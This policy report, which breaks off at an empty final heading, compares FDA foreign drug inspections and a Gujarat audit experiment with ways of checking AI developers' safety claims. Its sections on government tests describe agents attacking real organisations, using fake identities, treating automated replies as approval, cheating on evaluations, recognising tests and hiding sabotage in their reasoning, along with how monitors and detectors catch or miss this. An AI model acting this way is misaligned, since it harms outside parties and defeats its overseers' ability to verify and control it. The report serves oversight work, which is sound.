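The FDA's foreign inspections have had the same weaknesses for years. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2007) found that the agency relied on domestic inspectors to volunteer for foreign trips and announced its visits in advance. Inspectors could not easily stay longer if they found a problem, because they usually had other plants to visit on the same trip.

In 2019 the FDA was still giving foreign drug plants up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections, while its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, according to GAO. Staff at the agency's offices in China and India did make some surprise visits, but they took part in only 27% of inspections in China and 10% of those in India. American law did not require any notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*. The agency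 had practical reasons to give it, including unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for escorts in restricted economic zones, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022).

Companies also helped arrange the visits. In an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, the journalist Katherine Eban (2019) describes hotel staff in India passing on inspectors' itineraries, which executives at different companies then shared in a WhatsApp group. Some companies took inspectors shopping, golfing or to the Taj Mahal.

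Translation is a less obvious weakness. An inspector who asks a laboratory worker why she ran a test twice may hear the answer through a translator chosen by the company. The FDA could not judge the translator's competence or confirm that the translation was complete. It planned to start a trial of State Department translators in China in May 2020 and compare the results. In July 2025 it told GAO that it could not begin the trial until it had the resources.

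The FDA also had too few investigators. In November 2021, 8 of the 20 posts for investigators who work only on foreign inspections were vacant, as were 5 of the 15 investigator posts in the China and India offices. The pandemic also left a backlog. The agency made three foreign inspections between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. Plants that the FDA had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, made up 30% of its planned routine inspections in 2020 and more than 80% in 2022. That left little time for plants that looked risky for other reasons. A later study found that foreign inspections had still not returned to their earlier level, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*.

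During the pandemic, the FDA asked plants for records, watched live video, tested samples and used foreign regulators' reports. GAO concluded that records and video help assess quality but cannot replace a routine inspection. An authority that sends AI developers written questions is in much the same position as the FDA in 2020.

### What surprise visits found

In January 2014 the FDA began giving Indian plants one business day's notice or less, starting with the Ranbaxy plant. The inspectors were due on a Monday, but the official who arranged the trip feared a leak and moved it to Sunday morning. According to Eban, the inspectors found dozens of workers preparing documents for the next day, filling in and backdating training, cleaning and laboratory forms. They also found a notebook that listed the papers the workers still had to forge.

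This visit is unusually direct evidence of how advance notice affects what inspectors find, because only the day changed. Had the inspectors come on Monday as scheduled, they would probably have found complete files. At another plant, inspectors saw perfect paperwork for sterility tests, then discovered that the samples did not exist.

Figures for the whole programme are harder to interpret. Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60%. That is a relative increase, such as a rise from 10% to 16%. Because the new rules applied to every inspection in India, the only comparison available within India is with earlier years. Inspectors may also have become more suspicious after Ranbaxy's guilty plea, or may have visited worse plants.

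An invented example shows how much the choice of plants can matter. Suppose inspectors find serious faults at 30% of high-risk plants and 10% of the others, whether or not the visit is a surprise.

| | Visits to high-risk plants | Visits to other plants | Serious findings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with notice | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| After, without notice | 60% | 40% | 22% |

The rate of serious findings rises by 57%, almost exactly the increase Eban reports, only because inspectors went to different plants. The FDA did start with a plant it had reason to distrust, since glass from that plant had ended up in millions of tablets. To isolate the effect of surprise, a regulator would have to group plants by risk and then randomly choose which plants in each group get advance warning.

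The FDA ended the programme in August 2015. It told GAO that the programme had lacked a proper protocol and evaluation criteria, and that the FDA needed to analyse the data. Eban dates the decision to July and notes that the agency was under political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. Both accounts could be true. The FDA kept some of the changes. It no longer involves plants in travel arrangements, and colleagues now brief investigators before each visit.

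A second programme started in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. The FDA planned to use a statistical model to make a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, according to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced (NSF's *US FDA* (2025)). With only 20 announced inspections in India to compare with the 94 unannounced ones, chance could easily hide a real difference, such as true rates of serious findings of 22% without notice and 14% with it.

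The FDA evaluated the Indian part in April 2023 and was still assessing interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. Members of Congress had found "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the foreign programme. If some of that variation comes from the inspectors, a fair comparison would also require that the strictest inspectors not make most of the surprise visits.

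On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants. It also promised clearer rules for refusing lodging and transport from the companies it inspects. The agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms often had weeks to prepare. This is a good reason to inspect foreign plants more, but it does not show how much more inspectors would have found without advance notice.

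There are few figures on what has happened since. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026) reports that the share of inspections at Indian plants with the most serious finding fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, even as visits became more frequent and less predictable. Industry figures in Chemical Industry Digest's *Indian Pharmaceutical Production Units Excel in 2023 US Inspections* put the share at 26% in 2014 and 13% in 2023. The two sets are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the share halved between 2014 and 2015, though the short-notice initiative was still running for most of 2015. The plants may well have improved, perhaps because they expected surprise visits, but a fall over ten years cannot show the effect of a decision made in the final year.

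Surprise inspections also fail if word gets out or staff act quickly. At Hetero, an Indian company, closed-circuit cameras recorded people shredding documents in the middle of the night, hours before an FDA inspection. The inspectors learned of it by reviewing the recordings.

### Why foreign plants let inspectors in

FDA inspectors have no police powers in India or China, so a plant can turn them away. But the FDA can take action against any firm that refuses entry or tries to delay or limit an inspection. In practice, a firm must consent to inspection to sell drugs in the United States, the world's largest and most profitable pharmaceutical market.

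The FDA's main tool is the import alert, which lets border staff hold a company's products without first testing each shipment. An alert takes effect at the American border, so the agency does not need an Indian court to enforce it. Lawyers advising foreign drugmakers tell them to bear in mind how easily the FDA can issue one, according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Analyze Developments with Unannounced FDA Inspections of Foreign Facilities* (2023). The plant where workers were backdating forms lost access to the American market this way. The FDA also avoids the difficulty of collecting a fine abroad, because an alert penalizes the company through lost sales.

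A regulator can also refuse to approve a new product, as China's did with 30 drugs. The FDA inspects some plants before deciding on an application. A company waiting for approval has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Once a product is on sale, the regulator has to act against something that patients already use.

This leverage weakens when a country needs the product. India makes about 40% of the generic drugs that Americans take, so blocking imports from a large Indian plant could cause shortages. A government whose hospitals and ministries depend on one developer's AI model would face a similar problem if it threatened to suspend the model.

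### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anyone can buy a packet of tablets and have a laboratory measure what is in them. An independent laboratory could have discovered, without seeing the company's files, that Ranbaxy's acne drug broke down too quickly. A foreign authority can test a released AI model in a similar way, for example by checking whether its filters block dangerous requests.

If a developer falsified its logs of a model's training data or past incidents, an official could not prove them wrong by buying and testing the product, as a drug regulator might.

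Drug plants must also follow detailed rules about what staff record and when, so an inspector can treat a missing record as a violation in itself. Current AI laws and codes contain far less detail about logs, so an authority that copied China's rule could end up punishing companies for not keeping records that no law required.

Import alerts have no close equivalent for a model that a developer uses only internally, because the model never crosses a border. An authority could restrict the developer's public products until the developer answered questions about the internal model, but the authority would need a legal basis for linking the two and a market that the developer did not want to lose. The United States was the Indian drug industry's biggest customer when the FDA began its surprise visits, and few foreign governments have a market nearly as important to an American AI developer.

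## Spot checks on an AI developer

A foreign authority cannot easily send inspectors into an AI developer's offices in San Francisco, but it can test the model the company sells without permission. If testers use ordinary accounts that the developer cannot trace to a government, the developer cannot prepare for them, just as Indian drug plants could not prepare for inspectors who came a day early. The other checks in the table require the developer's consent or a legal power.

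| What the authority examines | What it needs | A claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| A released model, through its public interface | Untraceable accounts; skilled testers; permission or a legal exemption if the terms of use ban attacks on the filters | "Our filters block dangerous requests" |
| A model supplied before release | Consent, or a power such as the AI Office's under Article 92; isolated computers; a secrecy agreement | "The new model keeps to its assigned task" |
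| Logs of the developer's own tests | Consent or a legal demand; a secure place to read them; search software | "We found five incidents in 90,000 runs" |
| Incident tickets, which staff open when something goes wrong | As for logs, plus rules for handling personal data and unrepaired flaws | "We learned of the incident on 12 August" |
| Access records, which show who opened a system or file and when | As for logs, plus a staff list | "Only 40 approved employees could use the model" |
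| Staff, in interviews | Agreement of the company and the employee, or a power to question; the authority's own interpreter; protection from retaliation | "Our safety team reviews every major release" |

In a spot check, the authority chooses which records to open and gives the developer little time to tidy them. It learns more by combining sources. For example, a ticket might show that an engineer recorded an intrusion on 12 August, and access records might show that a company lawyer read the ticket two days later. In an interview, an inspector can ask the engineer who searched the logs to repeat the search while the inspector watches. A live search is much harder to fake than a written description.

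The access inspectors get in a spot check should depend on the claim they are checking. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use a scale of access in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that runs from observing a model's behaviour, through reading documents, to examining its internal workings. They argue that observing behaviour can show that a model has a certain ability but can't show that it has no hidden aims. A model that hides an aim during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

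### How many records to check

Suppose that a share *f* of a developer's records is false and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being true, so the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *f*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

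n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of a developer's records are false, an inspector needs to check 299 records chosen at random to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). If 5% are false, 59 records are enough (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up).

| Share of records that are false | Records for a 95% chance | Records for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
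| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A sample of 299 records is enough whether the archive covers 30,000 runs or three million, because the archive's size hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. If the check finds no false records in the sample, the false share of the whole archive is probably below 1%, though some records may still be false.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every false record on sight. An inspector who recognises only 60% of false records would need to check 498 records instead of 299.

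Finding rare events takes much larger samples. In the invented case of the 90,000 test runs, the best estimate was 225 escapes, or 0.25%. A sample of 299 runs would have only a 53% chance of including one, and the inspector would need 1,197 runs for a 95% chance. If there had been just five escapes, the inspector would have to open about 45% of all the runs for the same 95% chance. A better method is to search the whole archive for warning signs first, such as connections to unapproved addresses, and then sample both the flagged runs and the rest. Sampling the rest shows how much the search misses.

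### Finding what the report leaves out

Checking the entries in a report can expose false entries but not missing ones. Suppose a company knows of 60 incidents and describes 40 of them truthfully. An inspector could compare all 40 with the company's files and find nothing wrong. To detect the omissions, the inspector has to sample runs at random from the raw logs, decide which ones the company should have reported, and look for those in the report. Baker and colleagues similarly divide the checking of large-scale computing into verifying that declared uses are what the developer says they are and verifying that there are no undeclared uses.

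A company could also remove runs from the raw logs, so the authority needs evidence that the logs are complete. Run numbers should have no gaps, the computing time in the logs should roughly match the cloud supplier's bill, and every contact in a victim's logs should appear in the company's logs.

If the company cooperates, an authority can test its logs by planting events. A trusted employee makes test machines contact the authority's server at secret times, and the inspector later looks for those contacts in the logs. If the logs miss 10% of such contacts at random, planting 29 gives a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. The test doesn't work if the people who keep the logs know which contacts are planted.

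### Fingerprints and tamper-evident logs

A hash, or digital fingerprint, lets an inspector detect changes to a file. It is a short string computed from the file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 version, whatever the file's size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The developer can send the authority the hash of each day's log without revealing anything in the log. If the authority asks for that log months later, it can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one the developer sent.

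In a tamper-evident log, software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone deletes an entry from April, every later fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy the authority holds. If the software also arranges the fingerprints in a tree, the developer can prove that one record belongs to a log of a million by disclosing that record and about 20 fingerprints, without revealing the other records.

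In a spot check, the developer should first state how many records it has and hand over the fingerprint of the whole set. The authority should draw record numbers at random only after that, and the developer should open those records the same day. A developer that knew the numbers in advance could clean up the 299 selected records before it sealed the log.

A matching fingerprint proves that a file has not changed since the authority received the fingerprint, but not that the file was true or complete to begin with. An engineer can write a false entry, switch off logging for a run or keep a second log hidden from the authority. Fingerprints also cannot reveal changes made before the first deposit, so an authority should ask for fingerprints before there is an incident to investigate.

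Public reports need the same care as logs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, lists six sets of changes made to the report in its first four weeks, including the removal of a chart. OpenAI disclosed these changes, but an official who relies on an online report should still save a dated copy.

### What British government tests found

The public evidence on government checks comes mainly from tests of models, and some of the most detailed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, it gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyberattack filters to measure the models' full ability.

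On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. When AISI reviewed the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 runs and going back to 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

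These figures imply that Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how the models usually behave. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents used, so the runs were not independent. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt named some systems as out of bounds but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet.

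An inspector who opened 31 of the 122 runs at random would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one of the ten, but only a 25% chance of opening the worst one.

OpenAI wrote in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that later figures from AISI's tests put the two models in the opposite order.

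| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted, forbidden targets during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 0% of runs | 55.4% of runs |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 flags | 73 flags |
| Completed attacks on outside software during simulated hacking tests | AISI | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |

Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI's first test involved only two planted services, and the company acknowledges that a score of zero there gives limited evidence about other tasks. AISI modelled its test on recent real incidents and set it in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. OpenAI's results support the claim that Astra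 resisted those particular temptations, but they do not establish the broader claim in the summary.

OpenAI did disclose AISI's early results in the card, which reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 samples (12%), and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. But these figures come well after the summary and include none for Sol, so readers could not see that Astra had done worse than its predecessor until AISI published the comparison 25 days later. The 12% and the 29.2% may reflect different settings or different definitions of an attack, and an official should ask which before quoting either.

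AISI's other findings agreed with OpenAI's account. It found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In December it published a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished, and Sol always failed. These results fit OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

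Succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts leaves some doubt about a model's reliability, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would do the same in about one of every 20 sets of 12 attempts. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company network, such as the lack of real users and cloud services.

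### Whether the tested model is the one in use

AISI ran these hacking tests with the developers' cyber filters off, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do but does not show what a customer could get it to do. After the Zero Energy result, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. An authority can check this claim by repeating part of a test on the public model with its filters on, in a closed simulation and with the developer's permission.

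A developer that chooses which version to supply could pick an early, weaker one or one with extra safety training. It may also have good reasons to keep changing the model after the test. A model's name doesn't guarantee which version was tested, either. OpenAI says in its card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

Fingerprints help here if the authority can calculate them itself from the model's files, both when it tests the model and after release. The files should include the filters, standing instructions and list of tools as well as the weights, because changing any of them can change the model's behaviour. If the fingerprints differ, the developer should explain what it changed, because even a harmless change of file format produces a new fingerprint. A match does not prove that the company's servers run those files for customers.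 Verifying that would probably take secure hardware or an outside examiner. An easier but weaker check is to put the same few hundred questions to the tested and released versions and compare how often they refuse.

A test's limits matter as much as the version tested. AISI has shown that agents appear more or less capable depending on how much computing power they can use, so a low score may reflect a low compute limit. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which means a high score may come from a shortcut. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI described the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities.

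### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which supports OpenAI's claim. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that had three days to test Astra, found these signs in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

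Suspicion that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often flagged AISI's environment as a possible simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out its flaws. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the 29.2% is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models had called real systems simulated before attacking them.

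Inspectors should ask to see a model's reasoning as well as its answers. AISI studied cases in which models continued sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of these cases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. An inspector who saw only the answers would have missed this mismatch between reasoning and presentation.

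Some methods examine the model's internal activity instead. Seth and Sankarapu cite detectors of this kind that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. These detectors require access that outside examiners rarely get. If deception is rare, most of the responses they flag would also be honest. For example, if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a check of 100,000 responses would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones.

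### Security risks and too few inspectors

AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, yet its July test put outsiders at risk. It had not built a way to monitor the runs live. It is now adding one, and it now requires a specific justification for internet access. In an earlier experiment, an agent inside one of its isolated test systems worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator. A less experienced authority should start with tests that cannot reach the internet.

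Copies of raw logs need at least as much protection as incident notices, because the logs may also contain personal data and passwords. A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. An authority without secure premises could inspect the files on the developer's computers instead. The developer could then see which records interested the inspector, so the authority should choose its random sample and have the developer seal the log before the visit.

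A shortage of skilled staff may be the biggest limit on spot checks, as it was on the FDA's inspections abroad. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt.

Reading the results is also slow. That model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if nine-tenths of them repeated earlier text, one person would need about nine weeks to read a single run. Inspectors therefore have to use software to find suspicious passages, then read only those closely, as AISI did in July. AISI has released Transect, a free tool for this.

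Small authorities can share some of the work. AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to collaborate on testing methods and share research findings. A country with only two or three inspectors could leave the large simulations to such a partner and check records itself. If each record takes no more than an hour to read, one inspector could check 59 in under two weeks and would probably expose a developer that had falsified 5% of its records.

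## Having a third party attest to a report

An authority with two or three inspectors cannot check every developer's records itself. It can instead ask for an attestation, a statement signed by an outside examiner that specified claims in a report are true. The attestation adds little credibility unless the examiner saw the evidence, was free to disagree and would face consequences for signing a false statement.

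### From claim to signature

The developer and the examiner first agree on the exact claim to be examined. In the invented letter of 30 June, the developer wrote that it had reviewed "comparable runs", which is too vague for anyone to attest to. "We searched all 90,000 runs for connections to unapproved addresses and found 225" is specific enough to be checked and found false. They then agree which logs, incident tickets and staff the examiner may consult. If the company kept no traffic logs before 10 May, the claim can cover only the period from that date.

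The examiner next tests the claim, using much the same methods as a government inspector in a spot check, and states how confident it is. Accountants use two levels of confidence. With "reasonable assurance", the examiner gives its opinion that the count is correct in all important respects. With "limited assurance", it says only that it noticed nothing to suggest the count is wrong. The difference can be large, because even if the examiner rechecks 299 random runs that the developer called clean and finds no escapes, about 900 of the other runs could still contain one.

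A named person signs and dates the statement, and the examiner accepts liability for it. Examiners' contracts often cap what they would pay and allow only the client to rely on the statement. A foreign authority should therefore ask to be named in the statement as a recipient entitled to rely on it. Otherwise the authority may have no claim against the examiner if the statement is false.

### Following a policy and being safe

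An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy without finding that its model is safe. For example, OpenAI's late notice to Australia would have complied with the framework OpenAI published a few days later, and an auditor could truthfully have certified that.

Readers cannot tell from the label "audit" or "assurance" alone which kind of finding a report contains. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues follow accounting in using "audit" for a check of results and "assurance" for a broader examination that includes the process behind them. Their method combines interviews, a rubric of good practice and a standard report. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. They do not claim to show that a good process causes good results, and neither system resembled a frontier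 model.

A finding that a model is safe needs much stronger evidence than a report of its test results. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. Behavioural tests cannot rule out hidden aims, so an examiner could reasonably sign the statement "the model completed 12 of these 100 tasks" but should refuse to sign "the model will not deceive its users".

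### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to choose an examiner comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

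Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. By random choice, 240 kept the ordinary system and 233 got a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
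- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect checks.

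| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges put the figure at 59%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often in the reformed group. Better incentives therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

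About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

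The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got them as a package. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that such pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also had good reasons to expect the changes to depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor, and without an adequate fee, an auditor could not afford to take the measurements. An authority that copied only the random assignment should not expect an 80% improvement.

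### Outside investigators at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood Research versions are the same report on two websites, so an official should count them as one source.

OpenAI let in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and the company's own investigation and repairs.

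The investigators saw more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. This was a good test of completeness, but they could run it only because they had two sets of records to compare.

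The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR could say whether any removal mattered, and it stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. An examiner that relies on companies to invite it back still has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors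 who relied on repeat fees.

METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not attest to what OpenAI said about them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. They also could not address what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

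### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments and reporting incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that the team's six members have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

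*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. They matter less to an official who only wants to know whether a reported fact is true, because METR can publish what it finds without having power over Anthropic, although it does need continued access, which only Anthropic can give.

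Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, and pays it directly. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but Accenture could have a large interest in Anthropic's success without owning any.

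OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them.
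- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

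The published terms for Apollo support Mowshowitz's criticism. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and it may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to tell which reason applied. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which partly makes up for these restrictions by letting a foreign official see where the gaps are.

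Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who saw the dismissals may tell evaluators less, so examiners should report whether they could speak to employees in private.

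OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. A foreign authority should read the protocols before the reports appear, so that it knows which findings OpenAI could have delayed.

### The White House accord and Illinois

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, companies pledged to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and a company could satisfy the pledge with either. CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting are still open.

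| Arrangement | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What a foreign authority can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI provided free model use | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The account of the agents' behaviour |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's usual policy is to take no fee | Anthropic and the public | Published findings, within METR's stated limits |
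| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting standards not settled | Little, without a second examiner |
| OpenAI's four pilots | OpenAI | METR usually takes no fee; ask the others | OpenAI and the public | Narrow findings on the agreed topics |
| White House accord | Each company | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing until an auditor reports |

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty is better than a pledge because a developer cannot cancel the audits when it dislikes the results, but the duty alone does not make the auditor independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's ordinary system. A foreign official who receives an Illinois audit should ask who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the audit tested the model or only compliance with the company's policy. The developer can send the complete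 report directly, without waiting for the state to share it.

### A Gujarat system for AI

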